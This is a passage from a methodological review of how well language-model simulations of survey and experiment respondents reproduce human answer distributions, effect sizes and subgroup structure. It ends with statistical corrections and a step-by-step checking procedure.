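| SD ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 (57%) | 0.90 (67%) | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance, in scale points | 0.31 | 0.16 (49%) | 0.12 (62%) | 0 |
| Error in item averages, in SDs | 0.31 | 0.16 (50%) | 0.11 (64%) | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between items | .36 | .21 (60%) | .19 (71%) | .12 |
| Variance along the strongest single pattern | .43 | .24 (64%) | .21 (77%) | .14 |
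| Average strength of correlation with ideology | .57 | .38 (60%) | .32 (76%) | .26 |
| Effect sizes relative to the human ones | 8.2 | 4.9 (46%) | 1.0 (100%) | 1 |
| Excess self-interest in games | .042 | .043 (−4%) | .044 (−7%) | .013 |

For the SD ratio, the calculation is (0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 57%. The median share of the gap closed across all eight measures was 53.5% for interviews and surveys and 69.3% for the fine-tuned model. It helps to check these percentages against the raw figures, because simulated effects were still typically almost five times as large as the human ones after 46% of the gap in effect sizes had been closed.

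The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the SD within them. If the difference stays the same and the SD halves, d doubles. Low spread can therefore exaggerate an effect even when the averages are right, but it explained only about 37% of the exaggeration in the simulations with interviews and surveys. The rest came from overly large differences between the averages. The estimate of the gap closed is uncertain because it is based on only five experiments, and its 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73%.

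More personal detail did not always produce more spread. When personas were short paragraphs that participants had written about themselves, the SD ratio was only 0.56, lower than with demographics alone. Interview-based personas had a ratio of 0.84, and survey-based personas 0.83. The content of a persona therefore matters more than whether it is in the participant's own words.

Unlike demographics, the interviews and surveys also helped distinguish between individuals. Simulations that used them gave the participant's own answer to 72.8% of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 60.4% for simulations that used only demographics. Choosing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added almost nothing. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

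Park and colleagues also asked for the probability of each answer for 200 of the participants. They scored the forecasts by

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts / squared error from always forecasting the sample's own shares).

The score was .03 with demographics, .21 with interviews and .28 with interviews and surveys. All three sets of forecasts were well calibrated, meaning answers given a 70% probability occurred about 70% of the time. But the forecasts were much more useful for predicting individuals' answers when the prompt contained information that distinguished one person from another.

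Some of the remaining variance compression is a normal result of predicting answers from limited information. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, had an SD ratio of 0.85. The simulations with interviews and surveys compressed variance no more than this model did, but those with demographics compressed it more.

The spread also differed between language models. With GPT-4o, the SD ratio was 0.94 for demographics and 0.91 for interviews and surveys, so the richer persona did not increase the spread. But GPT-4o was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points less accurate on the General Social Survey than Claude Opus 5.5. Given the interviews, it repeated the same answer in a second run 79% of the time, versus 96% for Opus, so some of its more realistic spread may have been noise. The GPT-4o simulations also used a different prompting method,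 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

When only the population distribution matters, an existing survey may be better than a simulation. On 132 questions, the public 2022 General Social Survey was closer to the participants' answer distributions than the simulations with interviews and surveys were, with an average total variation distance of .071 compared with .106. But the General Social Survey could not predict how each participant would answer.

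Several of the researchers founded or hold shares in companies that develop simulations of people. The study design and original analysis came before these companies, but the 2026 revision did not.

### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning on survey data reduced most of the errors further, and the rich personas were important to this improvement. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on demographics and participants' answers, without the interviews and surveys as input, the SD ratio was only 0.71 and the model closed a median of 28% of the gaps. It had learned the typical answer for the sample but had little information to distinguish one person from another.

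The fine-tuned model's effect-size ratio of 1.0 is also a median across five experiments, in which its effects were 2.0, 0.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2 times the human ones. It doubled one effect and eliminated another. The model had trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments, which a researcher would not have for a new experiment. In the games, it produced the same choice for nearly every participant.

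Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested fine-tuned models on countries and questions not in the training data. Their main data came from 21 questions about personal values in the European Social Survey. They found that training on one question at a time greatly improved the distribution for each question but did not produce coherent respondents.

Suppose 60% of people are satisfied with their lives, 60% are happy, and 50% are both. A simulation that draws the two answers independently can match both 60% shares, but only 36% of its respondents will be both satisfied and happy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for each question would be zero, even though the simulation misses the correlation between the answers.

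Huang and colleagues measured such connections with Cronbach's α, which rises when people who score high on one question tend to score high on related ones. These are their results for Qwen3.5-9B in countries that were not in the training data:

| Method | Average divergence per question | Average error in α |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | .084 | .625 |
| Training on single questions | .014 | .493 |
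| Training on answers in sequence | .045 | .089 |
| Combined method | .014 | .028 |

Training on answers in sequence lets the model use a person's earlier answers to predict the next one. This made the simulated respondents much more coherent, but the model reproduced the distribution of answers to each question less accurately than when it was trained on single questions.

The combined method trains one model to predict how often people choose each answer and another to generate completed questionnaires. The second model produces 16 candidates for each simulated person. Software then adjusts how often it selects each questionnaire until the share of each answer to every question matches the first model's forecast. This largely preserves the connections between answers, because the software keeps or drops whole questionnaires and never edits single answers.

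New questions were harder than new countries. On questions outside the training data, the combined method had a divergence of .024, compared with .075 without fine-tuning. When both the questions and the countries were new, the figures were .038 and .078. Fine-tuning can therefore improve distributions beyond the training data, but the benefit shrinks as the new survey differs more from the one used for training.

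### Alignment training

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on preferences. A person or another model compares pairs of responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This alignment training is a common explanation for low spread in model ratings, since it could teach a model to concentrate on a few acceptable answers.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested the idea with five pairs of open models, each with about seven billion parameters. One model in each pair had received alignment training, or an extra round of it. The models did two tasks without rating scales. In one, they named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. In the other, they judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

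For the colours, the researchers simulated 150 people and got two answers from each person for every word. They compared how much one person's two answers differed with how much different people's answers differed. If the two differences are equally large, the simulated people are interchangeable and all the variation is noise.

None of the models matched human diversity on the colour task, and only a few did on the similarity task, all without alignment training. The aligned models were generally less diverse than their unaligned counterparts, though the Gemma models were a partial exception. Random or scrambled text at the start of the prompt increased diversity more than personas did. As with the likelihood ratings, the personas may have had little effect on the answers, and the random text added variation that did not reflect any real differences between people.

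Alignment training was associated with lower diversity in most of these pairs, but the study does not show which part of the training was responsible, because the two models in a pair could also differ in their training data and methods. Murthy and colleagues suggest that pairwise preferences may be too narrow a record of what people value. People also disagreed more about politicians than about animals, and the models did not reproduce this difference. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this might be because alignment training focuses on political topics. They did not test either explanation.

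Alignment training is also unlikely to be the whole cause, since most of the models without it were less diverse than humans too. The tasks had no rating scale, so the results cannot show whether this training moves answers towards the middle or the ends of a scale.

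## Consequences for simulated surveys and experiments

Surveys and experiments usually produce statistics, such as the size of a treatment effect or the share of customers who are very satisfied. Many of these statistics depend on how much the ratings vary, so they can be badly wrong even when a model's average ratings are right.

### Inflated effect sizes

Cohen's d is the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation within a condition, so low spread inflates d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

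Suppose a message raises people's average rating from 3.2 to 3.6 on a 1 to 5 scale. The table adds two models whose ratings have half the human spread. The second model also places both averages 1.5 times as far from the midpoint as the human averages.

| | Averages | Difference | SD | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 and 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Model with half the spread | 3.2 and 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
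| Model with half the spread and stretched averages | 3.3 and 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

The two errors multiply. The model's d is the human d times the factor by which the model stretches the difference between averages, divided by the ratio of the model's SD to the human SD. Here that gives 0.33 × 1.5 / 0.5 ≈ 1.

The distortion can be far larger with real ratings. In the moral judgments that Schröder and colleagues collected, GPT-4o-mini's average ratings were about 1.3 times as spread out as people's, and its SDs averaged 0.09, compared with 1.59 for people. At those values, a standardized effect of 0.3 in people would become about 7 in the model's ratings.

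In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that had re-run published psychology studies with new participants. For each set-up, they collected 1,000 answers from GPT-4o or one of three small open models, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effects were larger than 4, and the largest was 21.6. No human effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies was larger than 2. Sometimes all the answers were identical, which made it impossible to calculate an effect.

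Most effects shrank as the temperature rose, but raising the temperature is not a reliable fix. At a temperature of 1.5, two of the models gave usable answers for only 5 of the 14 studies. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

Low spread can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With 1,000 answers per condition, a difference of 0.02 points is only 0.4 standard errors if the SD is 1.2, but 4.5 standard errors if the SD is 0.1. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect real effects, but that is unlikely to explain a figure this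 high.

### Studies that are too small

Researchers who plan an experiment often have to guess the SD, and a simulation looks like a cheap way to get one. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level requires about

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference².

This gives 142 people per group with the human figures from the table. It gives 36 with the narrower model's SD, and 16 with the figures from the model that also stretches the averages.

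A researcher who recruited 36 people per group would have about a 29% chance of detecting the effect, and one who recruited 16 would have about a 15% chance. With 16 people per group, only a difference of more than 0.8 points is significant, so a significant published estimate would be more than twice the true difference of 0.4 points.

A small human pilot is a much safer source for the SD than a model. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, 50 people are enough to estimate the SD to within about 20%, whereas several of the models described earlier had SD ratios near 0.5.

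### Endpoint shares, polarization and minority views

Companies often report the share of customers who choose "very satisfied", which depends on a single point of the scale. In the first worked example, the human respondents and both models had the same average rating, 3.45, but 25% of the people answered 5, compared with none of Model A's simulated respondents and 61% of Model B's. Estimating this share from a correct average requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the models get that shape wrong.

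Simulated data can overstate or understate polarization, as Models A and B show. They can also mislead when the total spread is realistic but is divided wrongly between and within personas. In the simulations by Suchecki and Florès, Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but mostly between personas. An analyst with only the simulated data would conclude that people's backgrounds and values largely determine their opinions.

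Minority views are the easiest to lose, because they disappear entirely if the model gives each simulated person the most likely answer. People who don't fit a familiar type are also hard to simulate. As Tigre and Souto (2026) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, the simulated votes in early work by Argyle and colleagues correlated with actual votes at .90 to .94 overall, but at only about .02 among political independents in 2020.

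Simulation can also distort the relationships between answers. Data from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees were poorly suited to predicting real performance and showed mediation effects that were absent among people.

### Why a larger simulation does not help

A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 × SD/√n on either side of it. Halving the SD makes the interval half as wide, as if the researcher had surveyed four times as many people. Simulating more respondents narrows it further at almost no cost. But the interval then measures uncertainty about what the model would answer on average, while the researcher wants to know what people would answer. The expected squared error is

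bias² + SD²/n,

and only the second part shrinks as n grows.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question that 40% of people would answer "yes" and a model that says "yes" 60% of the time. In the paper's example run, the confidence interval no longer contains the true value of 40% after about 18 simulated answers. With 1,000 answers, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 57% to 63%, a narrow range that excludes the true value.

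One remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers. The researcher takes similar questions that people have already answered, builds an interval for each from its first k simulated answers, and checks how often the intervals miss the human average. For a new question, the researcher uses the largest k that keeps misses rare enough. After an adjustment for the extra width built into the intervals, this k also estimates how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model.

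On US opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models, and its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On school mathematics questions, where the task was to estimate how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was only as informative as about 20 people or fewer. These numbers describe average performance over a set of questions, so a model may be much less informative on any one of them. They also apply to a new question only if it is similar to the ones tested.

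### What simulations get right

Models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) simulated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how to bid in an auction. Several laboratories had recently repeated all nine with people. Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models the participants' instructions and counted a hypothesis as reproduced if the effect had the right direction and a p-value below .01.

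Across 13 hypotheses and 11 models, this happened in 94 of 143 cases. The largest Qwen model fully reproduced seven of the nine experiments. Experiments with a single decision-maker were generally easier to reproduce than those in which participants had to interpret one another's actions. No model reproduced both the prediction that a short queue can be a sign of a bad product and the prediction that a long queue can be a sign of a good one.

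The distributions matched much less well. In a closer examination of one strong model, Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance from the human data in four of the nine experiments. In two others, the error in the average mattered more. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first often moved its average closer to the human one but did little to improve the spread.

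Spread matters for many business decisions. Suppose daily demand averages 100 units with an SD of 30, and a shop wants enough stock to meet demand on 95% of days. If demand is normally distributed, the shop needs about 149 units. If it relied on a simulation with the right average but half the SD, it would stock 125 and run out on about one day in five.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) examined the direction and size of an effect separately in one experiment. In the human version, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models received the same headlines and labels, with a short persona for each participant. The study measured the label's effect by partial η², which is the variance the label explains divided by the sum of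 that variance and the unexplained variance.

| | Effect of the label (partial η²) | Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | .003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 | about 0 |

All three models got the direction of the label's effect right. For two groups of equal size, the human effect corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1, which is barely noticeable, and Llama's to roughly 0.9, which is large. Llama also missed the political gap entirely, so dividing all of a model's effects by one correction factor can't repair them.

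GPT-5.2 came close to the human results even though the researchers set the temperature to 0. Repeated runs of the same prompt would have had little or no spread, but the ratings varied between headlines and personas, and the effect-size calculation included that variation. Low temperature inflates effects most when all the answers in a condition come from the same prompt.

The evidence that simulations predict the direction of effects is encouraging but not strong. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy decisions by small groups, and the treatment effects matched the direction found in human groups in five of six comparisons. Guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Saynova and colleagues propose using simulations to predict which published findings will replicate. Their best score on more than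 five studies was .77 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed replications and false alarms. Nine of the 14 findings had replicated, so predicting that all 14 would replicate scores .78.

Researchers usually test models on effects that are known to exist, which favors models that predict effects everywhere. The fairest use of models is to choose which treatments to test on people, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. A wrong prediction then leads to a missed opportunity or a wasted experiment, but it is not treated as a finding.

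Simulated responses can also preserve some of a questionnaire's structure. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated samples reproduced the way questions group into underlying traits in all but one of the studies. They did not reproduce the human distributions, variances or correlations between pairs of questions. Simulation may therefore help researchers spot a question that has been put in the wrong group, but not establish norms for interpreting scores.

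### Correcting the estimate with human answers

Rectification uses a small human sample to estimate a model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model's average prediction. Suppose a model predicts the survey answers of 10,000 people, and its predictions average 4.3. A random 100 of these people also answer the survey. For them, the predictions average 4.2 and the real answers average 3.7, so the predictions are 0.5 points too high on average. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4.3 − 0.5 = 3.8.

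With y for a human answer and ŷ for the model's prediction for the same person, the general formula is

estimate = λ × (average ŷ in the large group) + average of (y − λŷ) in the human sample.

The weight λ sets how much the model's predictions count. The formula gives the ordinary human average when λ is 0 and the calculation above when λ is 1.

The correction removes the bias for any fixed λ, provided both groups represent the same population, but the choice of λ affects precision. When the large group is very large, the variance of the estimate is the variance of y − λŷ divided by the size of the human sample. Suppose answers and predictions both have an SD of 1 and correlate at .3. Giving the predictions full weight (λ = 1) makes the variance of y − λŷ equal to 1 + 1 − 2 × .3 = 1.4, which is worse than the variance of 1 from ignoring them. The best weight is .3, which lowers the variance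 to .91, as if the researcher had surveyed 10% more people.

With the best weight λ, the effective sample size is n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. Low spread in the predictions doesn't reduce it, because λ can adjust for the spread. But the correlations are usually low. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which digital twins' answers correlated with the matching people's answers at about .2 on average. A correlation of .2 would increase the effective sample size by only about 4%.

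In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested rectification on one question about diet and two about economics and politics, with 100 human answers to each. They obtained predictions using two prompt-based methods and two based on fine-tuning.

| | Average error in the estimate | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | – |
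| Rectified, full weight (λ = 1) | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Rectified, best weight | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

A crude baseline that used random answers or the previous day's diet had an average error of 24%, lower than that of any simulation alone. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, for the diet question with detailed personas.

The drop in error is large, but most of it comes from the human answers. A random sample of 100 people has no systematic bias, so the model adds only a small gain in precision. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of human answers, it was better to use most of them for rectification than for fine-tuning.

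Results from larger surveys are similar. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tried the method on 83 questions from two US surveys, with census data on more than three million people as the large group. Using the best language-model predictions was equivalent to adding 2.6% more respondents on health questions and 2.8% on opinion questions. For conventional machine learning trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys, the gains were 12.2% and 7.5%. Language models are more competitive when a question is new. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as accurate as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

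According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a model that explains a share R² of the variance reduces the number of human answers needed to estimate an average by about that share. If the same rule held within each group of an experiment, a correlation of .2 (R² = .04) would reduce the requirement from 142 people per group to about 136. The earlier power calculation, which used the simulated SD, reduced it to 36.

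*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains that if a model is accurate for some kinds of people and poor for others, adding the poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. Rectification also leaves the simulated respondents unchanged and corrects one quantity at a time. To estimate the share of people who are very satisfied, the researcher has to code each answer as 1 (very satisfied) or 0 (anything else) and repeat the calculation.

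### When to trust, correct or abandon a simulated panel

Tigre and Souto offer rules for companies that use simulated customers. They distinguish a panel that contains the wrong people from one in which the right people give the wrong answers. Reweighting can fix the first problem if there are enough suitable profiles, but not the second. Their checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

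| Check | Continue | Take care | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share of the panel left after weighting it to match real customers | above 10% | 1% to 10% | below 1% |
| Lowest rank correlation between different models' subgroup estimates | above .80 | .50 to .80 | below .50 |
| Slope of human answers on simulated answers in each subgroup | 0.5 to 1.5 | – | outside this range, or opposite in sign |

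In an invented example, a company surveys 200 customers about a cleaning product. The slope is 1.12 for young urban women, 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44 and 0.48 for rural women over 55. The company can trust the simulation for the young women, should correct it for the men, and should abandon it for the older women.

To make the correction, the company needs a list of everyone it invited, with each person's characteristics and simulated answer, and a record of who responded. It also has to assume that, among people with the same recorded information, willingness to respond does not depend on the answer. When Tigre and Souto broke this assumption in computer simulations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

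The most useful rule is that trusting a simulation requires checking it against human data. The emotion survey showed that agreement between models can't justify that trust. The exact thresholds are less convincing, because 200 customers divided among several segments are too few to reliably distinguish a slope of 0.48 from one of 0.50.

The slope also misses two kinds of error. It is still 1 if every simulated answer is one point too high. It is also 1 if the model gives each person the correct average for their type, even though the simulated answers then vary far too little. A slope near 1 therefore supports comparisons between customers, but not estimates of an average or of the share who are very satisfied.

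### Questions that need only an average

The best argument for ignoring the distribution is that some decisions do not depend on it. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, gives this argument a mathematical form. If a researcher predicts a value f for every person in a condition where ratings have an average of μ and a variance of v, the expected squared error is

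v + (μ − f)².

No prediction can remove v, so the best choice is f = μ, whatever the shape of the distribution. A model that predicted every condition's average exactly would be perfect for this purpose, even if its answers never varied within a condition. For example, a company that only wants to know which of ten product ideas has the highest average rating doesn't need the model to reproduce the spread of ratings. The purchase surveys by Maier and colleagues offer some support, since direct ratings ranked products fairly well despite very poor distributions.

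The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that a model's averages are accurate. Yang proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's error approaches v plus the square of a bias that more training data may never remove. The training data must represent the population being studied, and the method does not cover new kinds of experiment. Researchers still need human data to measure the bias.

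GPT-4o-mini's moral ratings differed from the human averages by 0.89 points on average, which adds at least 0.79 to the expected squared error. The average rating from four randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error below 0.79.

Averages are enough to identify the product with the highest average rating, but researchers also need the spread of ratings to judge whether its lead could be due to chance, and to calculate effect sizes, confidence intervals and sample sizes. Errors that cancel out overall can still differ between groups and distort comparisons between them. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression that used them was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

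### A checking procedure

A researcher who wants to use simulated answers could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the quantity that the decision depends on, such as a ranking, an average, an endpoint share or an effect size, and how large an error would be acceptable.
2. Collect answers from at least 100 people in the target population, with exactly the same wording and scale. Use some of the questions to choose the model, prompt and temperature, and keep the rest for testing. As *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* found, a set-up that works on one scale may fail on another.
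3. For each test question, compare the averages, SDs and endpoint shares, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein distance. Repeat the comparison for every subgroup that matters to the decision.
4. Calculate the same distance between random halves of the human sample, and between the human answers and a simple rule such as equal shares for every option. If the model does worse than the simple rule, stop.
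5. For an experiment, include at least one treatment that is known to have no effect on people, and check whether the simulation finds one anyway.
6. If only the ranking or direction holds up, use the simulation to decide what to test on people. If the predictions also correlate with individual answers, use them in a rectified estimate. In either case, take the SD for the power calculation from the human sample.
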